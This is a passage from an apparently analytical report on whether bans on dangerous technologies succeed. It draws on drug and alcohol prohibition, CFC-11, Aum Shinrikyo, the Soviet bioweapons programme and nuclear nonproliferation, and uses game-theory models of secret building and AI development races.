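Premise two is only partly right about CFC-11. Illegal producers did make the gas after the ban, but on a much smaller scale than the industry the ban had closed. Global emissions peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s, 27 times the increase that alarmed scientists in 2018. The gap in production would be smaller, because so much of the illegal gas is still in foam. The ban on a related gas, CFC-12, also seems to have lasted. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, treat the decline they found as evidence of a successful phase-out.

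Detection was unusually easy in one respect, because CFC-11 escapes into the air and has no important natural source. Even so, scientists took about five years to publish the evidence. A secret laboratory may release nothing that a distant station can measure.

### Aum Shinrikyo's chemical weapons

Outside estimates put the assets of the cult Aum Shinrikyo at between several hundred million dollars and more than a billion. By common estimates, it spent about $30 million on chemical weapons and had about 80 people working on them. Its chief chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry and reportedly joined because the cult had better research facilities than his university.

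In June 1994 the cult released the nerve agent sarin in the Japanese city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. In March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The cult had hoped to make sarin by the tonne but never came close. A month after the Tokyo attack, two Americans with very little money killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb.

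Aum did worse with biological weapons, which as far as anyone knows killed nobody. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study of the cult for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he explains that a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". Published knowledge was therefore more useful to the cult in chemistry than in biology. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the second edition of the study, draws on key insiders and describes difficulties in both programmes, so even the chemistry took more than repeating what a paper described.

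Aum is a weaker example for premise two than it first seems. It made a nerve agent without help from any government, but it was no more self-sufficient than the Chinese foam makers. Universities had trained its scientists, other chemists had worked out the methods decades earlier, and lawful companies sold it what it needed. A ban could not have removed this supply, because it came from the ordinary chemical industry, which also produces medicines and pesticides.

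The case is weaker evidence about whether a narrower ban would have worked. Japan had no specific law against making or possessing sarin until April 1995, the month after the Tokyo attack. An earlier law would not have changed the cult's intentions, but it might have given the police a reason to search the cult's buildings after the Matsumoto attack, when there was already some evidence that it was making sarin.

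### When supply can be cut

A ban is most likely to cut off illegal builders when the product has few producers, its inputs are expensive and easy to see, and no legal product is easily mistaken for it.

The sedative methaqualone, which Americans knew as Quaalude, came fairly close to meeting these conditions. In the early 1980s only a few factories in the world made the powder in quantity, and American officials persuaded the governments concerned to restrict it. The last legal version left the American market in 1984, so dealers could no longer get the pills from pharmacies or pass off their own as medicine. The share of American high-school seniors who had taken the drug in the past year fell from 7.6 per cent in 1981 to 1.5 per cent in 1987. Use of other sedatives fell too, so the ban explains only part of the decline. In South Africa, where demand remained high, illegal laboratories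 took over the supply.

The number of producers matters because inspectors can regularly visit ten factories but not ten thousand workshops. This number can vary between stages of production, so a government can concentrate on the stage with the fewest producers. With CFC-11, for example, the raw material came from far fewer places than the foam.

A ban is harder to enforce when a legal product looks or works like the banned one, even if the rules are strict. Foam made with CFC-11 looks like foam made with a permitted gas, so buyers and inspectors need a test to tell them apart. A security guard who may lawfully have a pistol can sell it to a young man who may not. Every exemption for a lawful user creates this problem, though a government can limit the damage by keeping exempt users few and counting what they hold.

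If a technology requires materials that are expensive and hard to hide, that can protect people even after the knowledge of how to build it is public. No private group has built a hydrogen bomb since *The Progressive* published an article on how one works, probably mainly because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are still very hard to make and governments guard what they have. If someone found a cheap way to produce them in a small building, much of that protection would be gone, while the article would still be available.

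## When a ban raises prices, potency or the rush to build

When a ban makes a product scarce, its price usually rises. Chicago's gun brokers, for example, charged about three times the legal price. High prices discourage buyers, but they also bring in more money per sale. Some economists argue that bans can therefore draw money into illegal markets, and can also push sellers towards stronger products or make people hurry to act before the law changes. Each effect depends on conditions that many technologies don't meet.

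### Prices and total spending

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, modelled what happens when a government punishes the producers of a banned good. Sellers compete, so the price equals the average cost of getting one unit to a customer:

*P* = (*c* + *A*)(1 + *θ*) + *θF*

Here *c* is the cost of making a unit legally, *A* is what the seller spends on hiding it, and *F* is the penalty per unit if the police catch him. *θ* is the odds that they catch him, so a 20 per cent chance gives odds of 0.25. For a hypothetical drug with a *c* of $10, an *A* of $5 and an *F* of $40, the price at those odds is 15 × 1.25 + 0.25 × 40 = $28.75, nearly three times the legal price.

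Total spending then depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. For a price rise of 10 per cent:

| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | down 5% | down 20% |
| Total spending | 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045, up 4.5% | 1.10 × 0.80 = 0.88, down 12% |

People buy less in both cases, but spending rises only if demand is inelastic (an elasticity below 1). If the invented drug has a constant elasticity of 0.5, the ban cuts purchases by about 41 per cent but raises spending by about 70 per cent.

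Estimates of the price elasticity of demand for illegal drugs vary widely but centre on about one-half, according to Becker and colleagues, so a 10% price rise would cut consumption by about 5%. A crackdown on sellers that raises prices may therefore reduce the quantity of drugs sold while increasing the total spent on them. Consumption probably falls further in the long run, because addicts take time to change their habits.

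In the model, most of that money pays for hiding the goods, replacing what the police seize and compensating sellers for the risk of punishment, so the average seller makes no more profit than before. Sellers who escape the police do earn more when penalties rise, because the higher price compensates them for a punishment they never receive.

The model also assumes that illegality itself doesn't deter customers. A company that sells to hospitals would lose them under a ban, whatever price it charged, so both the quantity sold and total spending would fall. This is why a ban could ruin the legal sedative company in the earlier calculation while increasing cocaine dealers' revenue. Becker and colleagues say the evidence on whether illegality itself reduces demand is unclear.

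They conclude that a ban on a good with inelastic demand is hard to justify, even if enforcement costs the government nothing. With an elasticity of 0.5, a ban is justified only if each extra unit does more than twice as much harm to others as it is worth to its user. Many drugs may fail this test, but a technology with a real chance of causing a catastrophe would pass it easily. They think a tax would often reduce consumption more cheaply. However, a tax would leave the legal industry running, along with whatever intrinsic risk that industry carries.

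### Alcohol Prohibition

From 1920 to 1933 the US Constitution prohibited making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. Nobody kept reliable records of illegal sales, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, inferred how much people drank from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. They estimate that consumption fell at first to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose over several years to 60 or 70 per cent. Consumption just after repeal was almost the same as in the last years of Prohibition.

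The pattern fits an illegal industry that took a few years to organise, but the indicators are imperfect. Deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease, fall soon after heavy drinkers cut down, because the liver partly recovers. They can take years or decades to rise after people start drinking more, so they may understate the rise in drinking during the 1920s. Arrests for drunkenness depend partly on how strictly the police enforce the law. The level of drinking just after repeal is also hard to interpret, because the Depression had left many people with less money for drink.

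Jeffrey Miron later became more sceptical that Prohibition had reduced drinking much. In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, Miron (1999) allowed for other influences and found that Prohibition had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. In *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, Dills and Miron (2003) found that state prohibitions had hardly affected cirrhosis. They think earlier federal measures against alcohol may have contributed to a fall in cirrhosis before 1920, so simply comparing the years before and after 1920 can mislead.

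Miron suggests three possible reasons for such a small effect. Drinkers may not have cared much about the price, although many other studies find that they do. The ban may have made alcohol more attractive because it was forbidden. Or prices may not have risen much, because bootleggers could evade the law cheaply and paid no taxes. He finds some support for the last explanation.

That is hard to reconcile with price quotations that the economist Irving Fisher, a supporter of Prohibition, collected at the time. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they show beer rising by more than 700 per cent, brandy by 433 per cent and spirits by 270 per cent. A few quotations can't establish what most people paid, but in these the price of beer more than doubled relative to that of spirits.

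### Do bans make drugs stronger?

Bulky goods are harder to hide. Suppose smuggling costs $1 a litre, whatever the drink. A 350-millilitre beer at 5 per cent alcohol contains as much alcohol as 35 millilitres of whisky at 50 per cent. Smuggling adds 35 cents to the price of the beer and only 3.5 cents to the whisky. If each drink cost 20 cents before the ban, the beer now costs 55 cents and the whisky 23.5 cents.

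Adding the same fixed charge to two versions of a product makes the better one relatively cheaper. Economists call this the Alchian-Allen effect, and *The Opioids of the Masses* (2026) applies it to opioids. The drug-policy version is called the "iron law of prohibition". Undark's *How Iron-Clad Is the Iron Law of Prohibition?* (2023) traces that phrase to a 1986 essay by Richard Cowan, who wrote that "the more intense the law enforcement, the more potent the drugs will become".

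Alcohol provides the best evidence that a ban can raise potency. The Cato Institute says Americans drank more spirits, in absolute terms, during Prohibition than before. If total alcohol consumption still fell by a third, as Miron and Zwiebel estimate, people must have drunk much less beer. So the typical drink became stronger while people drank less alcohol overall.

In 2017 the public-health researchers Leo Beletsky and Corey Davis applied the argument to American opioids. Users had moved from prescription painkillers to heroin and then to fentanyl, a synthetic drug. Fentanyl is so compact that, by one estimate, ten industrial barrels could have held all of the illicit supply that entered the United States in 2016.

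But fentanyl is also extremely cheap. Brookings' *The Opioid Crisis in America* (2020) puts a kilogram of nearly pure fentanyl at about $5,000 online, against $50,000 for a kilogram of heroin in the United States. Fentanyl is about 30 times as potent, so a dose costs roughly one three-hundredth as much. Traffickers would have wanted to switch even if smuggling had been easy. (The ban isn't entirely absent from this comparison, since the American price of heroin includes the cost of smuggling it.)

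Legal drugs can become stronger too. Caulkins and Humphreys (2023) note in a Manhattan Institute issue brief that seized cannabis averaged no more than 5 per cent THC, its main active ingredient, before 2000. Within a few years of legalisation, state-licensed shops were selling cannabis flower at over 20 per cent THC and extracts at close to 70 per cent. Caulkins also told Undark that much fentanyl reaches the United States in 120-milligram pills containing about 2 milligrams of the drug. If traffickers were very concerned about bulk, they would press the pills after crossing the border.

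A more direct test of whether scarcity makes drugs stronger came in 2023, when fentanyl seems to have suddenly become scarce in North America. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) combined government data with Reddit complaints about a "drought". The powder became weaker, apparently because dealers who ran short diluted what they had. The average purity of seized powder fell from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to about 11 per cent by the end of 2024, according to *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* (Petrova, 2026). Filter's *Fentanyl Pill Purity Has Dropped by Nearly Half Since 2024* gives 10.3 per cent for 2025.

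Deaths involving synthetic opioids also fell, from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024, according to Liu's (2026) testimony to the US House of Representatives. The most likely source of the shortage is China, which supplies many of the chemicals used to make fentanyl and had tightened its controls on them. Deaths fell at about the same time in Canada, where traffickers make their own fentanyl instead of importing it from Mexico. This suggests a problem further up the supply chain. Vangelov and colleagues admit that conclusions about Chinese policy are speculative. A reply from the Cato Institute gives more weight to the overdose antidote naloxone, safer patterns of drug use and the end of the pandemic. These could explain the fall in deaths, but not why the powder became weaker.

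Axios' *China's fentanyl crackdown led to a stunning drop in U.S. overdoses* (2026) quotes the same researchers, who see little evidence that tougher enforcement inside a country makes drugs more expensive or harder to get. If they are right, arresting dealers often does not cause the price rise that Becker's model starts from.

The iron law may still describe part of what happened next. The Journal's *Weapons-grade chemical carfentanil surges as dangerous substitute for fentanyl* reports a resurgence of carfentanil, which is about 100 times as strong as fentanyl and has killed hundreds of people. American drug officials think the Chinese controls probably led Mexican traffickers to add it to weak fentanyl. This harm from the crackdown is so far small compared with a fall of 25,000 deaths in a year. Carfentanil had also spread about a decade ago, but it declined sharply after China banned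 it, according to FOX 7 Austin's *A chemical 100 times stronger than fentanyl is fueling US overdoses*.

Some bans do harm without favouring compact products. After Britain banned a wide range of new recreational drugs in 2016, users of the new stimulants seem to have gone back to cocaine, and deaths in which doctors detected cocaine rose sharply. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* describes a similar return to older drugs in Germany. After police seized opioids in Indianapolis, fatal overdoses rose nearby for up to three weeks. Jennifer Carroll, one of the researchers who found this, blames uncertainty about the dose rather than potency itself, because people who lose their usual dealer don't know how strong the next dealer's drugs are.

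A shift to stronger products is therefore most likely if, as with whisky, much of the smuggler's risk comes from bulk, a stronger version already exists, and customers will accept it.

### The rush before a ban

People may also do more of something if they expect to lose the chance later. In 2008 the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn called one such case the "green paradox". If the owner of an oil field expects climate policy to reduce future demand, he may pump his oil sooner, before it loses value. That lowers the price today and raises emissions before the policy takes effect.

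Suppose the owner of a barrel of oil could sell it for $40 today or $80 in ten years. At 5 per cent interest, the $80 is worth about $49 now, so he waits. If he thinks there is an even chance of a ban on oil before then, waiting is worth only about $25, so he sells today. An expected ban can therefore speed up extraction if owners can pump faster at little extra cost. But it makes a field that still needs billions of dollars of equipment less attractive to develop at all.

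The evidence from American forests is more detailed. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids harming protected animals, and regulators and courts came to treat damage to an animal's habitat as harm. The red-cockaded woodpecker normally nests in pines more than 70 years old. Under the rules of 1985, a landowner with a colony had to protect between 60 and 300 acres, losing perhaps $30,000 to $200,000 in timber. Landowners without woodpeckers could cut any of their trees, including those that might attract the birds. A builders' association described this "scorched earth" technique in a guide for developers.

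*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) studied more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina from 1984 to 1990. Owners whose plots were closer to woodpeckers were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them at a younger age. *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* (Zhang) also found that owners near woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut trees and to clear the whole stand. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) found that owners of land on a published habitat map developed it about a year earlier than they otherwise would have.

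Later results suggest that the rush to cut depends heavily on who owns the land and how strict the rules are. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael, 1998) had already found that timber companies responded to the threat of regulation but other private owners did not. *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2004, draft) found little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s, possibly because the government had relaxed the rules by then. A 1992 draft manual roughly halved the protected area per woodpecker colony, and from 1995 owners could agree to protect their existing woodpeckers in return for a promise of no further restrictions.

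In national forests in the Pacific Northwest, the Act reduced logging instead. The managers and timber companies there didn't control the land as private owners do, so they couldn't cut the trees first.

The 2004 draft treats the risk of regulation as extra interest. Suppose that a stand of trees gains 5 per cent in value a year and its owner could earn 4 per cent elsewhere. He lets it grow. A 2 per cent yearly chance that woodpeckers arrive and make the timber worthless raises the return he needs to about 6 per cent, so he cuts. (This leaves out the value of replanting the land.)

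### Technologies that take years of research

Fentanyl is quick to make, and its recipe has been public for decades. A technology that needs years of costly research before the first sale is much harder to build illegally, even if customers would eventually pay a high price.

Suppose that the police have a 10 per cent chance each year of finding any illegal workshop. A drug maker who finishes a batch in a month loses less than 1 per cent of his batches this way, and each sale helps pay for the next batch. A research project that takes eight years has a 43 per cent chance of reaching the end. Its sales would have to be about 2.3 times as large as they would without that risk to make up for it, and someone would have to pay for all eight years before the first sale.

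An illegal inventor can't enforce a patent. If the product can be copied, other sellers will copy it and bring the price down before he has recovered his costs. High black-market prices therefore do much more to attract people who can make an existing product than people who would have to invent one. The main exception is a buyer who wants the technology at almost any price and can fund the work from the start, and very few buyers other than governments do both.

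Drug dealers have moved to stronger products partly because researchers working legally had already found them. *Old Drugs and New Challenges* describes how chemists created the nitazenes, a family of very strong opioids, in the late 1950s as possible painkillers. No regulator approved them as medicines, but after governments restricted many variants of fentanyl, illegal laboratories seem to have found them in the old research papers and didn't have to pay for the research themselves. If a technology doesn't exist yet, there may be no published research on a stronger version.

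A secret builder would still prefer methods that need less space, equipment and staff. A ban could therefore reduce the amount of research while shifting what remains toward such methods. Some opponents of a ban on large AI projects predict that it would speed up the search for more efficient methods. Whether that makes up for the lost research depends on how many capable people keep working after the legal funding ends.

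Researchers also rush to finish before a ban, but only when a project is near its end. Early on, the prospect of a ban deters investors, much as it made the sedative company drop its drug. The same risk makes a forest owner cut his trees early because he already has them, whereas the investors would still have to pay for the technology to be developed.

A company close to finishing would behave more like the forest owner. Suppose its product will be worth 200 in a year and its investors want a return of 10 per cent a year. Without the threat of a ban, it would pay up to about 9 to finish six months sooner. With a 10 per cent yearly chance of a ban, it would pay about 17 if the ban still allowed finished products to be sold. If the ban also took finished products off the market, finishing early would gain the company only a few months of sales. A researcher who mainly wants to publish would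 still have a reason to hurry, since a later ban wouldn't erase what people had already learned from the paper.

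## Why states build in secret, and when they have no reason to

A government doesn't need customers, so whether it obeys a ban depends largely on what it thinks its rivals are doing and whether it believes the technology would be safe under its own control.

### A game with two states

Suppose two rival states have promised not to build a weapon, and each secretly decides whether to keep the promise. If only one builds, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both build, neither gets ahead but both have paid for the weapon, so each loses 5. If neither builds, both get 0.

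Building is then the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival abstains, building brings 10 instead of 0, and if the rival builds, it limits the loss to 5 instead of 10. So both build and lose 5 each, although both would have preferred that neither did. (Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.)

Now give the weapon an intrinsic risk. With probability *q*, building it destroys both states, which costs each of them 100. A sole builder expects

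10(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 10 − 110*q*

This is negative once *q* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Above that level, a state that trusts its rival to abstain has no reason to cheat, even if nobody could ever catch it. (The exact threshold depends on the invented figures. If the disaster cost 20 instead of 100, it would be 33 per cent.)

What a state should do if it expects its rival to build depends on how the two projects might fail. They could fail together because both rest on the same mistake about physics. They could also fail independently, like two laboratories that each might have a leak. With a *q* of 20 per cent, a state expects:

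| | Rival abstains | Rival builds, projects fail together | Rival builds, projects fail independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −12 | −24 | −39.2 |
| **Abstain** | 0 | −28 | −28 |

If the projects would fail together, a state that expects its rival to build should build too. The rival's project would already create the danger, so abstaining would only leave the state behind if no disaster came. This is true for any *q* below 100 per cent. But neither state wants to be the only builder, so each would cheat only out of fear that the other will. With a *q* of 20 per cent, a state does better to abstain if it thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that its rival will abstain, and with a *q* of 10 per cent that threshold rises to 82 per cent. Assurance and inspection can be enough to keep both from building, and an honest state has a reason to welcome inspectors because it wants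 its rival to believe it.

If the two projects would fail independently, the second adds its own danger. When the danger from each project is above 9 per cent, a state does best not to build, even if it knows its rival is cheating. Between about 5 and 9 per cent, each state wants to build only if the other doesn't. That range could be unstable, because whichever state visibly commits to building first can keep the other out.

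### What the builder believes

A government acts on its own estimate of *q*, which may be wrong. If its leaders think *q* is 2 per cent when it is really 20 per cent, they expect to gain 7.8 by building alone but should expect to lose 12.

One optimistic government can be enough to make both build. Suppose one state puts *q* at 2 per cent and the other at 20, each knows the other's view, and both think that either both projects would fail or neither would. The first state builds whatever the second does. The second expects this and builds as well, though it thinks the result will be terrible. Convincing one government of the danger may therefore achieve little until its rival is convinced too.

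Each government may also think that its own scientists are careful and its rival's are reckless. If failures are independent, a state that puts the risk from its own project below about 5 per cent will build, no matter how dangerous it thinks the other project is.

Warnings from a rival are hard to believe, because the rival would gain by secretly carrying on after the other side stopped. This is an obstacle to any US–China agreement on AI, for example. A government is more likely to believe its own scientists.

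### Racing to finish first

In the two-state game, a builder can't make its project safer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which a builder can, but only by slowing down. They had AI in mind, but think the model also fits other races that give the winner a large advantage.

Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its project succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The "enmity" *e* runs from 0, for a team that doesn't care who wins, to 1, for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

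Suppose first that every team knows every other team's capability. The strongest team always wins, but its level of safety can be no higher than its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. If it were more careful than that, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. With an *e* of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the winner's safety is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

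Averaging over all possible leads gives the overall chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the cases in which teams know less. With an *e* of 1 and a *μ* of 4, their formulas give:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 8% | 33% |
| Every team's capability | 23% | 45% |

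More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is large, which means that ability matters much more than cutting corners. With a *μ* of 10, the risk falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Knowing more also makes the race more dangerous than knowing nothing, because a team that learns it is only just ahead has to hurry. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement. Trust also lowers the risk in the model. If two teams that know each other's capabilities reduce their enmity from 1 to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 23 per cent to 12 per cent.

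These results favour a ban that leaves fewer builders. They also favour merging rival projects, which Armstrong and colleagues think would usually help more. But the model assumes that a team with full safety never causes a disaster. In this report's terms, the intrinsic risk *a* is zero and all the danger comes from carelessness, *c*, which competition makes worse. The table would therefore understate the risk of something like mirror bacteria. In the model, teams also can't choose to stay out of the race.

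A later paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), models teams that either follow safety rules or ignore them and move faster. Teams copy each other's successful behaviour. Suppose ignoring the rules makes a team 1.5 times as fast and the final prize is much larger than anything earned along the way. Careful behaviour then prevails without outside help only if ignoring the rules carries a risk of disaster above about 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, everyone would be better off if all teams were careful, but carelessness spreads anyway.

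These thresholds are far higher than the 9 per cent in the two-state game, mainly because in this model a careless team that causes a disaster loses only its own winnings. A builder has much more reason to be careful if a disaster would also kill the people it is supposed to protect.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons, and that November President Nixon ended the American offensive programme. The British draft would have banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions from the final text, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

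At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme. It grew to 40 or 50 research and production sites and a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. FAS's *Biological Weapons* puts its peak staff at 25,000 to 32,000. Several factories were ready to start making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

In the first version of the two-state game, a state builds to get ahead of a rival that has stopped or to keep up with one that hasn't. Soviet officials could give both reasons. CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, presents the end of the American biological weapons programme as a chance for the Soviet Union to gain an advantage. But the KGB, the Soviet security service, told Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans were still doing the same work. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet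 Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that all the former weapons scientists he and Milton Leitenberg interviewed had to attend such briefings, though some found them crude. He thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the Americans had stopped, but may not have told their subordinates.

The FBI and the US Army had helped to spread the false story. After November 1969, they used a double agent to send Moscow messages claiming that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. Other officials found out and ended this in mid-1971. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises the book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, says the messages may have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed. After interviewing former officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the messages did not affect the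 decision. He adds that the Central Committee papers he obtained never mention them, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission is weak evidence about a decision taken in 1971.

Showing the Soviets the old American laboratories didn't help much either. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons buildings that the Americans were converting for cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials could always suppose that the work had moved to universities or private companies.

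The expansion also had causes that a game between two states leaves out. For decades the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, with Stalin's support, had suppressed genetics in the Soviet Union. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up with the West. He reportedly told colleagues that offering ten new drugs would get them nothing, while offering one weapon would get full support. Several scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in biological weapons. The military wanted any new technology that the Americans might have. CISSM suggests the programme may have been weapons-buying "run amok", because the means of delivering the agents were so poor. The Soviet aircraft that carried them couldn't reach any part of the United States except Alaska.

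Fear of destroying their own country does not seem to have deterred Soviet leaders. They had some reason to think the danger was manageable. Anthrax, one of their main agents, doesn't normally spread from person to person. A 1979 leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people but did not start an epidemic. Smallpox does spread, but almost the whole Soviet population was vaccinated against it. If the leaders' estimate of *q* was low, they were playing the version of the game in which building is always the better choice.

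The Soviet Union hid the programme from the treaty's other members until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. American and British officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close it. Gorbachev denied it existed, although Politburo papers show he knew about it. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation, and his government promised access to the military laboratories. Russian negotiators then demanded visits to American medical laboratories overseas and prior agreement on a long list of definitions. The talks ended in 1996 without opening the Russian military sites.

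There is some evidence that inspectors would have made a difference. In November 1986 the Politburo was already discussing destroying its biological stockpiles, because it expected foreign inspectors to arrive under a future chemical weapons treaty. After several delays, officials removed the stocks and the machines for filling bombs between 1989 and 1991. They continued the advanced research, which they could more easily describe as defensive.

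The case supports the saying that if a weapon is banned, only outlaws will have it, but less strongly than it first appears to. The Soviet Union signed the ban and broke it while the United States disarmed, but the United States had given up its weapons more than two years before it signed, so the treaty did not disarm it. The Soviet programme also drew on American work. Leitenberg says that nearly all its lines of research after 1972 followed lines already visible in the earlier American programme, and that the Soviets apparently copied bomb designs from reports the US Defense Department had carelessly published.

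### Why so few states have nuclear weapons

The larger danger from a nuclear weapon comes after it is built, from war and false alarms, whereas building a mirror bacterium might itself destroy the builder. A low *q* should therefore lead many states to build. In 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 by 1975. But by then only six states had tested a device, and Israel probably had weapons as well. There are nine nuclear states today.

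The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons. The other members promise not to build them and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear sites by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1974 India, which had not joined, tested a nuclear device that used plutonium from a research reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of reactors, fuel plants and other equipment.

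These controls concentrate on the hardest step, which is enriching uranium or separating plutonium. That work takes large plants or gives off detectable emissions, whereas a small laboratory may be enough to assemble the weapon. Inspectors therefore mostly watch the material, as *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains. Good detection may also lead a state to build up legal civilian technology that would let it make a weapon more quickly if it later chose to, instead of hiding a weapons programme.

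One member, Iraq, got round the inspections by building a large weapons programme at undeclared sites while inspectors visited the declared ones. They uncovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in 1991. The agency later gained broader powers, but only in countries that agree to them. Allison and Herzog note that detection has tended to improve in bursts after crises like this one.

The supplier controls also had gaps. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch contractor to a European uranium-enrichment company, took home centrifuge designs that helped Pakistan build its bomb. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Engineering firms in several countries made the parts, some without knowing what they were for. In 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme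 that December. Libya had bought a great deal of equipment and a warhead design, but it still had no working enrichment plant.

Determined buyers could therefore get round the controls, but they relied on knowledge and parts from lawful industry. The Khan network made the bomb easier to build for governments that could spend many years and large sums on it. It does not seem to have made it possible for any private group to get a weapon.

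How much credit the treaty deserves is disputed. American allies such as Japan and West Germany could rely on American protection, so they lost much less than the game's 10 by not building a bomb. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop secret weapons work. Many other states have no enemy against whom a bomb would be useful. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that some programmes failed because governments managed their scientists badly, which would have happened with or without a treaty.

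The number of states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty can't show how much it restrained them, because a state that doesn't want the bomb loses little by signing. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. But the reasons for not building a bomb can reinforce each other. An American guarantee is more likely to satisfy South Korea if inspectors can also show that Japan is not building a bomb. A state that only half wants a bomb may give up if suppliers refuse to sell it the equipment. The treaty probably did more to discourage such states than to stop a government like North Korea's, which was prepared to accept almost any hardship.

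### Inspections and military secrets

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that rivals may refuse inspections even if these can prevent cheating, because inspectors also see things they didn't come to check. Inspections must be likely enough to detect cheating, but must not reveal so much that the other side would rather use the information to attack or to win an arms race. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, there is no deal. Their model implies that if inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

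Coe and Vaynman's most striking example is Iraq in the 1990s. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors, mostly over Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that both hid the weapons programmes and guarded him. He had good reason to worry about inspections, because the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to contact plotters. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict between openness and security there would have been no war in 2003. That seems too confident, since some American officials wanted to remove Saddam whatever the inspectors found.

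Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory making civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Checking for this would have required inspectors, whom Britain refused to admit. It feared they would discover how few military supplies it had, which a British minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", and that France might then doubt Britain's promise of help against Germany.

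Better technology has sometimes solved the problem. An attempt to freeze the numbers of American and Soviet missiles failed in 1964, but the two countries agreed on limits in 1972, once they could count each other's silos by satellite. Satellites could not reliably track the smaller mobile missiles that the two sides wanted to ban in the 1980s. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them at its own factories. The 1987 treaty used more limited inspections. At one missile plant, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the American government thought the inspections were good enough.

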